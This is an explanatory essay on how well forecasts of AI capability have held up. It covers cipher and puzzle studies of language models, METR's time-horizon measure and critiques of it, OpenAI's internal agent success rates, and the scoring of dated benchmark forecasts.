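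The evidence is stronger when researchers change what a puzzle requires. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made trivial versions of well-known puzzles. A river-crossing puzzle, for example, becomes trivial if the boat can carry everyone at once. Leading models did very well on the originals but tended to fail the trivial versions, and their errors suggested they were relying on memorised solutions. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) describes similar failures in eleven leading models. The models rarely adjusted their reasoning when a puzzle was slightly altered, and some reproduced polished arguments that fitted only the original.

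These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The comparison is still informative, because a person who can solve the hard version of a puzzle normally finds the trivial version easier.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Mirzadeh also worked on *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which tested reasoning models on steadily larger puzzles and reported that accuracy collapsed beyond a certain size.

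One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, which involves moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that a model might run out of room to write the answer. A corrected version of the paper estimates 10 tokens per move. At that rate, a model that lists all M moves once needs about 10 × M tokens. A model that rewrites the list so far after each move needs 10 × (1 + 2 + … + M), or about 5 × M².

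| Disks | Moves | Tokens to write the list once | Tokens if the model rewrites it after every move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 630 | 20,000 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 325,000 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 5.2 million |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 335 million |

If the limit were 64,000 tokens, for example, no model could write out the solution for 13 disks, even with a correct procedure. But a single list of moves for 8 or 10 disks would fit easily, so the limit explains failures at those sizes only if the model keeps rewriting the list. A small error rate could also explain them. By the formula for compounding errors, a model that gets 99.9% of moves right would finish ten disks without a mistake only 36% of the time. Under either explanation, the model could have the procedure and still fail, but this doesn't prove that it has it.

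The other disputed puzzle was River Crossing. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* pointed out that the original test included such cases, which the models were bound to fail.

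*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a retest using only solvable cases, with 2 to 100 pairs, each repeated ten times. The reasoning model had the most difficulty with 4 or 5 pairs and a boat for three. With a boat for four, it did well at every number of pairs tested. Two pairs can cross together and one pair can row back, and repeating this moves any number of people safely. A boat for three can't hold two pairs, so the solver has to split pairs up and search for a safe order.

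Puzzle size was therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and the original River Crossing result is not evidence that size caused a collapse. The retest better fits a narrower prediction that reasoning models will struggle when a puzzle needs a lot of search. That prediction is also about which puzzles are harder, and it includes no fixed point beyond which models must fail.

### What *Embers of Autoregression* predicted

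In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) also based their predictions on the training objective, which is to predict each next word from the words before it (autoregression). They predicted only that certain tasks would be harder for language models than others, and explicitly did not claim that models were incapable of the harder ones.

McCoy and colleagues borrowed their method from biology. Clark's nutcracker buries thousands of seeds a year and has to find them months later, so one would expect it to remember places well. In tests it does better than the scrub jay, a related bird that relies much less on buried seeds. The researchers likewise asked what a system would be like if it had developed to predict the next word of internet text. They expected its accuracy to depend on how common the task is, how probable the correct output is and, to a lesser degree, how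 probable the input is.

The first effect follows from practice, since a common task appears in more training examples. The effect of output probability is more surprising, because it should appear even when a task has exactly one right answer. McCoy and colleagues derive it from Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

GPT-4 decoded a coded sentence as ending in "own" when the correct answer was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" P(input | output) measures how well a proposed answer matches the code, and P(output) is how probable the answer is as a piece of text. For a perfect decoder, the match is 1 for the correct sentence and 0 for every other, so the probability of the text makes no difference. But a neural network's estimates are rarely that exact. Suppose it gives the "owl" sentence a match of 0.99 and the "own" sentence a match of 0.01. If the "own"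 sentence is 1,000 times as probable in English, multiplying match by relative probability gives it a score of 10, against 0.99 for the "owl" sentence.

If better training then cuts the match for "own" to 0.0001, "owl" wins by about ten to one. The model would still get the sentence wrong if "own" were a million times as probable. Training can therefore greatly reduce errors while the remaining ones still favour probable text. McCoy and colleagues claim only that systems trained to predict text should tend to behave as if they did this calculation, not that they do it.

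Input probability matters because a model has seen rare words encoded less often than common ones, so it may have learned less about how to encode them. This affects performance only when the task depends on experience with particular inputs, so the predicted effect was weaker.

### The cipher results

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. One task used shift ciphers, in which each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 3 turns "cat" into "fdw". Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common in web text. Julius Caesar used 3, and people on internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers.

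GPT-4 decoded at least half of the sentences correctly for each of these three shifts, but fewer than 3% for each of the other 22. A person who could undo shifts of 1 and 3 could presumably undo a shift of 2 as well. The table gives some of GPT-4's other results.

| What varied | Task | More probable case | Less probable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Forming a word from one letter of each word in a list | First letters: 76% | Second letters: 3% |
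| Task | Sorting words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse order: 32% |
| Output | Decoding a shift of 13 | Ordinary sentence: 51% | Scrambled words: 13% |
| Output | Reversing a list of words | Ordinary sentence: 97% | Scrambled words: 53% |
| Output | Moving "a", "an" and "the" back one word | Ordinary sentence: 83% | Scrambled words: 2% |
| Input | Encoding with a shift of 13 | Probable sentence: 21% | Improbable sentence: 11% |

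Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but it mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. The theory therefore predicts almost no difference in accuracy between sorting numbers in ascending and descending order. GPT-4 sorted them correctly 82% of the time in ascending order and 80% in descending order.

The researchers also predicted which mistakes the models would make. They replaced one word in each sentence with an unlikely one, encoded the sentences, and asked the models to decode them. Both models gave the likelier word more often than the correct one, for example "others" instead of "otters". GPT-4 had hardly learned to decode a shift of 10, and it sometimes produced famous quotations instead of decoding the text, including the beginning of Hamlet's soliloquy.

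Some results fitted the predictions less well. GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, although 13 is by far the most common in web text. When forming words from first letters, it scored only a little higher on common words (76%) than on rare ones (67%). GPT-3.5 did not show the input effect on the encoding task.

### The same test on a reasoning model

OpenAI's o1 was a harder test of the theory, because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to reason. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the study on a preview version. o1's error rate in decoding shift-cipher sentences depended on how probable the answer was. It was 8% for the most probable sentences, against 49% for GPT-4, and 53% for the least probable, against 87% for GPT-4. Training had reduced errors in both cases, but by a much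 larger proportion when the answer was an ordinary sentence.

The effect of task rarity nearly disappeared with o1. It scored 99.9% on forming words from the second letters of other words, a task on which GPT-4 had scored 3%, so GPT-4's result was not a permanent limit.

McCoy and colleagues made some of the tasks harder, because scores of almost 100% on both versions of a task would hide any difference between them. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1 was again better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also did better with a cipher shift of 13 than with a shift of 12, except on the most probable sentences. It used many more reasoning tokens to form a word from the second letters of the words in a list than from their first letters, though its accuracy was almost the same. On three of the five pairs of tasks, however, the number of tokens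 hardly differed.

McCoy and colleagues suggest two causes. The model generates its reasoning as text, so the reasoning may lean towards probable wording. The model may also favour a line of reasoning because it leads to a plausible answer. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) offers some anecdotal support for the second idea. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, decoded a shift cipher correctly, but it repeatedly questioned the answer in its written reasoning because it "does not make sense in English". In an encoding test, it worked through the steps correctly but gave the wrong final answer.

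*CipherBank* (2025) found frequent errors on names in several models, including DeepSeek-R1. The theory would predict this, since an unfamiliar name is improbable text, but the benchmark wasn't designed to separate that effect from others.

The most recent evidence concerns rare tasks. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 80 programming problems in deliberately odd languages that few people use. The best model solved all 80 problems in Python or JavaScript. In Befunge-98, the odd language where models did best, the top score across five prompting methods was 11.2%.

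The Python results show that the models could solve the problems, but rarity may not have caused the whole drop, because Befunge is also awkward to use. Its programs run in several directions across a grid, and an experienced programmer would find it difficult too. Comparing shifts of 12 and 13 isolates the effect of rarity better, because both require the same procedure. None of these newer studies repeats that comparison on a model from 2026, so it isn't clear how much of the effect remains in the best current systems.

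### Whether reasoning training and tools excuse a failed prediction

Sceptics often reply that later successes came from reasoning training, search and tools, so what they said about next-word prediction still stands. How good this reply is depends on what they originally claimed.

Bender and Koller have a strong case that modern chatbots don't count against their predictions, because their definition of a language model excludes such systems. GPT-3 met that definition, so its skill at arithmetic does count against them.

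In May 2026, Marcus wrote that his essay "Deep learning is hitting a wall" had been about the limits of pure scaling. If so, gains from code interpreters don't refute it. But the title refers to deep learning as a whole, and a gain from reinforcement learning is a success for deep learning, even if it isn't one for scaling alone.

*The Illusion of Thinking* tested reasoning models, so its supporters can't attribute a later success to reasoning training. They can, however, fairly discount a model that solves the Tower of Hanoi by writing a short program to print the moves, since the original question was whether the model could produce the moves itself.

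A critic who cites a reasoning model's mistakes as evidence about next-word prediction can't then attribute its successes to something else. McCoy and colleagues avoided this inconsistency by saying in 2023 that a complete analysis would have to include later stages of training. When they tested o1, they could attribute both its improvement and its remaining bias to the two kinds of training it had probably received. But this makes their theory harder to refute, because almost any mixture of the two effects would fit it. To avoid that, they would have to predict how much bias should remain after a given amount of reasoning training.

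### Which predictions held

Informal arguments that language models could never do something have a poor record on tasks where anyone can check them. Bender and Koller were wrong to argue that language models trained only on text could not do sums, and the developers of GPT-3 were wrong to suspect that its design prevented it from telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. A claim of this kind has to hold for every prompt, model size and training method within its scope, so a single success can refute it.

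The exception is Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem about what a transformer can compute in one pass. It also states a flat limit, which still holds if the usual conjectures in complexity theory are true. It has held up because it applies only to an exactly defined system, which excludes models that write out their steps.

Comparative predictions have lasted better. Improbable answers were harder than probable ones for both GPT-4 and o1, although o1 was far more accurate overall. But not every comparative finding has held up. o1 did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones until researchers made the tasks harder, and better statistical analysis undercut much of the evidence in *GSM-Symbolic*.

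Comparative predictions hold up partly because they are weaker claims. The theory behind *Embers of Autoregression* ranks cases by difficulty but doesn't predict a model's score on any of them, or when a model will be good enough to use. It is mostly useful for showing where to look for mistakes. For instance, someone who uses a model to copy a list of unusual surnames should check whether it has replaced any with more common ones.

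## Whether benchmark trends show what AI can do in real work

Most of the trends and predicted limits so far rest on benchmark scores. But a forecast can predict a score correctly and still be wrong about what a system can do. Suppose someone predicts that METR's time horizon will reach a working month in 2027, and it does. An employer who then gives an AI system a month-long project may still get nothing usable, because METR's tasks have clear goals and the project may not. Critics who make this argument can accept the trend in scores but doubt that the scores measure the work people care about.

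Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A written driving exam is a valid test of whether someone knows the rules of the road, but not of whether they can park. A benchmark can likewise be valid for one purpose and not for another. Forecasters mostly need to know whether higher scores go with better results outside the test, and almost nobody had the data to check this until 2026.

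### Tasks a computer can mark

Benchmark designers want marking to be cheap and repeatable, so they favour tasks that a program can check, such as code that must pass a set of tests. That excludes much of what people do at work. Lee points out that colleagues may disagree about whether a finished job was done well.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* draws on differences that METR itself had listed between its tasks and real ones. METR's tasks can be scored automatically, involve no other agents, and rarely require careful use of a limited resource. Few penalize a single mistake, and the environment mostly stays the same unless the AI system changes it.

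Automatic marking also affects training. In a list of the time-horizon paper's limits, published on METR's website in January 2026, one of its authors noted that developers can use any automatically gradable task for reinforcement learning, so models get the most practice at the kind of task that benchmarks contain. Suppose a program can mark 40% of the work in some job. If AI's success rate rises from 30% to 90% on that part and from 10% to 20% on the rest, a benchmark will show a gain of 60 percentage points, while the gain across the whole job is 30 points.

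METR also rated its longer tasks for "messiness", using 16 features that make real work hard. Witkin observes that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and he argues that this should have been the main result. This is a fair criticism of the level of ability that METR's chart suggests, but those models date from early 2025 or earlier. METR's original paper also found that models were improving at similar rates on the messier and cleaner halves. Neither half measures how fast models improve at work that a program cannot score.

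The horizon also depends on the type of work. According to METR's list, it is 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee is about two minutes. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. This is puzzling because higher-priced jobs presumably take longer, and the METR author writes that he still doesn't know the reason.

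### Contamination and saturation

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers appear in a model's training data. Witkin reports that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplied 97 of METR's original 170 tasks, have public solutions. He identified 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks that METR used. Eleven of those groups had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. These figures indicate how much contamination was possible, but not how much it raised any score. Contamination could affect the trend as well as individual scores if newer models memorize more of their training data.

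Saturation limits how long a benchmark stays useful. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU's exam questions in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Since 2024, leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, according to Lee. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so it is hard to score much above 93% without cheating. The plateau alone therefore doesn't show that progress has stopped.

Developers then move to a harder test, and forecasters have to link the old scores to the new ones. Harder tests are also expensive if people must be timed doing the tasks. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. It may also be hard to find someone who can take a month off to do it.

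### The people METR timed

Witkin most harshly criticizes METR's data on how long people took to complete the tasks. METR recruited people mainly through its employees' professional networks and had 286 successful attempts at the 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task. It also paid by the hour, so slow workers earned more.

METR paid bonuses as well as hourly wages, which weakened the incentive to work slowly. Under the rules Witkin describes, someone who earns $75 an hour on a task that takes people four hours on average would get a $150 bonus for succeeding and another $300 for beating everyone else's time. Taking an extra hour would bring in $75 but might lose the $300. Working slowly therefore pays only for people who don't expect to be fastest, though with a few attempts per task, that could still be most of them.

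Other choices make the tasks look shorter than they are. METR leaves out people's failed attempts, even though a person giving up after six hours is evidence that the task takes longer than that. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that including failures raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If the people METR timed were faster or slower than average by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of about 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

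ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, those tasks would look too short and the trend too flat. Apart from this possible bias, Witkin's criticism of the timing has a limited effect on estimates of how fast AI is improving. The criticism matters more to an employer, who needs to know how long a task can be before the AI system fails at it.

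### An audit of the forecasting record

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones but concluded that the public data could not support the forecast. He collected records for 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon, so a curve relating the two would rest on those seven systems. Developers had stopped disclosing compute for most closed models, and none of the 35 models with public weights in his sample had a METR horizon.

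Costa also measured how far METR's change of tasks in January 2026 distorted its scale. Among the seven systems with results on both the old and new task collections, a doubling of the old horizon went with a 2.3-fold increase in the new one (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.6). He calculates that detecting a distortion of only 10% would take about 31 systems tested on both versions.

METR produced 52 of the 71 measurements in Costa's record, or 73%. These measurements share tasks and methods, so any flaw in those affects all of them. The 73% figure probably exaggerates the concentration, because the 52 measurements are 50% and 80% horizons for 26 systems, and both horizons come from a single curve fitted to each system's results. If each METR system counts once, METR's share is 26 of 45, or 58%. Costa also selected the sample himself, and it does not cover all evaluations of AI. He concludes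 that a forecast that gives a date is also a claim about the measuring instrument, and that the forecaster should defend both.

### What happens inside OpenAI

The best field evidence so far comes from AI companies' records of their own work. In September 2026, OpenAI reported using an AI system to classify sessions in which its researchers gave tasks to coding agents. The system estimated how long each task would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. Over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

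In a November update, OpenAI used a revised method to estimate how often agents finished tasks on their own. Between March and October, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI's update, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Some rows may overlap because OpenAI published both broad categories and specific tasks.

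| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. In an extreme case, if researchers delegated only inference code in March, and by October 39% of what they delegated was monitoring, the success rate would rise from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. In September, OpenAI reported notable growth in the use of agents for monitoring and technical help, the two kinds of work at the top of the table. But it also said that researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks,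 which would tend to lower the success rate. Nobody outside the company can tell which effect was larger.

### Nearly half of the tasks, or sixteen minutes

Naam interprets the same data very differently in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. He estimates that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes. His estimate for Google, which published similar data with its Gemini 4 Argon model, is about 9 minutes.

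Both descriptions can be true. METR's logistic curve has two unknowns, the 50% horizon and the slope, so two success rates determine it. In the table, the midpoint of each range is its geometric mean, 2.8 hours for the first and 5.7 hours for the second.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Slope of the curve (b) | 1.0 | 0.66 |
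| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By October the curve of success rate against task length had become so flat that an agent with a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task was 80% reliable only on tasks of up to about 15 minutes. In seven months the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, which is a doubling every five months, but the 80% horizon grew by less than a third, so the same results can support either optimism or scepticism.

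The sceptic's figure of 16 minutes is much less certain, because it is far below the length of the shortest tasks used in this calculation. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, while the 50% horizon would hardly change. Naam used more of OpenAI's data and adjusted the result upwards for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools, so his figure matches the one in the table partly by chance.

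A curve this flat also suggests that task length only weakly predicts whether an agent will succeed. Pooling work that agents do well with work they do badly flattens the curve, so the 80% horizon describes a request drawn at random from everything researchers delegate. A manager who delegates only monitoring gets 79% success, whatever the mix of task lengths. This may be why researchers value agents that look unreliable on average. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 preferred working with the latest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

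Whether the 50% or the 80% horizon matters more depends on how much harm a failure does. A researcher who can see at a glance that a program doesn't run loses little by trying. METR notes in its list of limits that some tasks are worth automating only at 98% success or more, because mistakes do serious harm or are hard to spot. On the October curve, the 98% horizon would be about 20 seconds, but that number means very little. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no marking errors.

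### Why benchmarks suggest hours

Naam compares these results with estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among models that METR had tested, a gain of about five index points corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon. Applying this rule to newer models gives horizons of roughly nine hours, which is 33 times the horizon at OpenAI, and roughly six hours, which is 41 times the horizon at Google.

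Those are inferred from an index, not measured directly, but an error in the index is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 25 points on the index, which is more than the 16 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled professionals who are new to the task, whereas OpenAI's estimates refer to work in its own research organisation. Naam cites an estimate that someone who already knows the code might finish up to ten times faster. If the full tenfold speedup applied, METR's nine-hour task would take an insider 53 minutes, and the gap at OpenAI would shrink from 33-fold to about threefold.

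The agent is also at a disadvantage when it lacks context. METR's tasks are self-contained, but a real request may depend on a conversation from last week or on why a colleague wrote the code the way they did. Researchers also phrase requests vaguely, and some requests have no solution. Naam allowed for this, but it is uncertain how much to allow.

METR and OpenAI's researchers also choose tasks differently. METR picks tasks that it expects models to manage within a year or two. OpenAI's researchers may keep the most delicate work for themselves, which would make the agents look more capable than they are, or delegate tasks just to see whether the agents can do them, which would make the agents look less capable. An AI system also estimates the lengths of OpenAI's tasks. If it misjudges them, the horizon is wrong even when every success and failure is recorded correctly.

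The benchmark charts may be right about METR's tasks and badly misleading about a typical request at OpenAI, so none of this evidence supports Naam's statement that they are simply wrong. His more important claim is that the gap is growing. A constant 33-fold gap would only delay a forecast, by about 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months, whereas a growing gap would mean that AI improves more slowly at real work than on the benchmark. Naam bases this claim on the 80% horizon from June to October, which is the hardest quantity to estimate. The 50% horizon in the table grew almost as fast as benchmark trends, though a change in what researchers delegate could have contributed to that growth.

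### Work that needs judgement

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America, which cites MIT Technology Review. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tasks directly test work that automatic scoring leaves out. So far the results show only how well the tested models perform, because measuring a trend requires testing later models on the same tasks.

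AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a separate experiment that gave agents a whole research project. The experiment used two unpublished AI papers, whose authors worked with the researchers and wrote down their main research questions. Agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have seen the results in training or found them online.

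The reviewers, who had written the original papers, rejected both of the agents' attempts. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but abandoned them after trying low-quality or synthetic data. When their own AI reviewers raised problems, the agents added caveats instead of changing course, and they finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate. The human reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach.

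Benchmarks can also understate what AI can do. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR employee describes agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, work that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than expected from the agents' measured time horizons. METR's *June 2026 progress report* says that agents at AI companies complete software projects of days or weeks where progress is easy to verify, but are significantly weaker elsewhere. An agent can keep testing and correcting its work when it has a clear specification, but may not detect its mistakes when the goal is vague.

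The length of task that agents can manage ranges from minutes to months, depending on how clear the goal is and how easily the agent can check its progress. A single time horizon averages over these differences, so it depends on which tasks the benchmark's designers chose.

### Rating what a task demands

Zhou and colleagues (2025) try to separate these factors in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 rubrics, each for one kind of demand, such as reasoning, specialist knowledge or awareness of one's own uncertainty. A language model uses the rubrics to rate a question on every scale, starting from 0 for no demand. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. This resembles a time horizon, but each model gets 18 scores, measured in levels of demand instead of hours.

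For example, checking a training run and designing an evaluation might each take a person three hours. A forecaster who knows only the time horizon has to give an agent the same chance of success on both. The rubrics might show that the tasks need similar technical knowledge but that designing the evaluation needs much more judgment about what is relevant. An agent with strong technical knowledge but poor judgment of relevance should then be able to check the training run but fail to design the evaluation.

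Zhou and colleagues rated questions from 63 tasks and collected 15 language models' answers to them. They then trained a program to predict from the ratings whether a model would answer a question correctly. To test the program on unfamiliar material, they held back whole tasks, and then whole benchmarks, from its training. It predicted success better than methods that learn directly from the text of the questions, and its advantage was largest on the unfamiliar material. This is encouraging because predictions about real work concern tasks that were not in the benchmark.

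Still, these were benchmark questions with known answers, and predicting office work from benchmark results is a much larger step. The study covers models available by early 2025, so it doesn't show how well the method works for the agents of late 2026 on jobs that take hours. A task's description may also leave out some demands, such as adapting when a manager changes the goal halfway through. The ability levels come from testing a model, so a forecaster would have to extend 18 trends instead of one to make predictions about a model that doesn't exist yet.

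### Testing the link between scores and work

Researchers could measure the gap that Naam describes more directly by giving people and agents the same tasks. A company could draw a random sample of real requests, time its own staff on some of them, and give agents the same requests with and without the background that staff have. Comparing the agents' two sets of results would show how much context matters. The staff's times would show how much of the gap comes from timing outsiders rather than staff.

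METR has tried one matched comparison, using cost instead of time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement. The task was to speed up the training of a small language model, which volunteers had been doing for two years. METR estimated that a person spends about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. The six AI models it tested had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, and the apparent gains of two of them turned out to be noise. Unlike a pass mark, this measure counts partial progress and the cost of failed attempts. But it covers a single task, where results are judged by how fast the model trains.

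Forecasters would also have to say in advance how a score converts into results at work. Someone who thinks the gap at OpenAI is constant could predict that the 80% horizon at the company will double from 16 minutes to about 32 when the benchmark estimate doubles from nine hours to 18. If it reached only 20 minutes, Naam would be right that the gap is growing. Without a stated conversion, either side can explain any result afterwards by pointing to context or a change in the tasks.

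A test of progress in real work would need to use the same tasks each time. OpenAI's monthly figures come from whatever researchers happened to delegate, so they could rise because agents improved or because the work got easier. OpenAI could distinguish the two by rerunning a fixed, confidential sample of past requests with every new model. It would need to replace some requests as they became too easy, and run enough models on both the old and new requests to make the results comparable.

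## How dated forecasts of AI capability have scored

Some forecasters have predicted the score AI systems would reach on a benchmark by a given date, and many of those dates have passed, so their forecasts can be compared with the actual results. A few forecasters built explicit models of AI progress, but most relied on judgement, informed by the trends they knew about. Most claims about what language models can never do have no date, so they cannot be scored in this way.

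### Scoring rules

The simplest check is how far the outcome lies from the forecaster's median, the value they think the outcome is equally likely to land above or below. Another check is coverage, the share of outcomes that land inside the forecaster's stated intervals. For 90% intervals, that share should be about 90%. Very wide intervals make this easy to achieve, so their width matters too.

For yes-or-no questions, forecasters often use the Brier score:

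(p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores as follows:

- If the event happens: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09
- If it doesn't: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A person who believes the chance is 70% can expect an average score of 0.21 by saying so, but 0.30 by claiming to be certain.

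### Steinhardt's forecasts for 2022 and 2023

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for a $5,000 prize pool on each question. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared the first year's forecasts with the results.

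The biggest surprise was MATH, a set of competition problems that the group had released. At least one person had told them the set was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do. The best score in 2021 was 6.9%, the forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, forecasters expected 57% and the result was about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasts. Progress on a video benchmark was also somewhat faster than expected. Progress was slower than expected only on adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests whether image classifiers can withstand deliberate distortions.

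The MATH result came from Google's Minerva model, released on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so a day earlier the same forecast would have been almost six points too high. When progress comes in jumps, a forecast's score can depend heavily on the date chosen to test it.

Hypermind's software limited how wide a forecast could be, which may explain part of the MMLU miss, but it doesn't explain the MATH miss. Steinhardt had also commissioned a MATH forecast for 2026 from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record that faced no such limit. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that the 2026 score would be higher than the one Minerva reached in 2022.

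Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. Their median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing models would already give 74.2%.

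His method used a simple causal account. He listed the ways models might improve at mathematics and estimated how much each would add. Most of these improvements happened, though he forgot that bigger models would also train on more data. The forecasts did well, but they covered only two questions, and he made them just after seeing how badly everyone had underestimated the previous year's progress.

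### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting general events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to what later happened in AI.

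| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the Brier scores are 0.95 for superforecasters and 0.84 for experts. Both are terrible, and they are close together even though the experts thought the event almost four times as likely. The negative logarithm of the probability, the formula used for a language model's training loss, shows the difference more clearly. In base 2, the superforecasters score 5.4 and the experts 3.5.

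By 2025, the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, on subjects from AI to nuclear weapons. Individual participants did no better than two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still didn't beat trend extrapolation.

This is consistent with the backtests on older technologies, but it is weak evidence about AI, where benchmark scores were changing fast. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly.

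### Forecasts for 2025

People who followed AI closely did better on the next set of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people recruited mainly through X and a newsletter. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so the group was unusually optimistic about the speed of progress.

| | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
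|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
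| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

OpenAI announced a FrontierMath score of 24% for its o3 model around the time of the survey. People who saw the announcement had a much smaller rise to predict, which makes the FrontierMath forecast less impressive. Still, the benchmark forecasts were far closer to the actual results than those of 2021.

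The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Its starting figure was out of date, since the three companies' actual rate at the end of 2024 was around $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, when it grew nearly fivefold, and even tripling the corrected figure gives only $19 billion.

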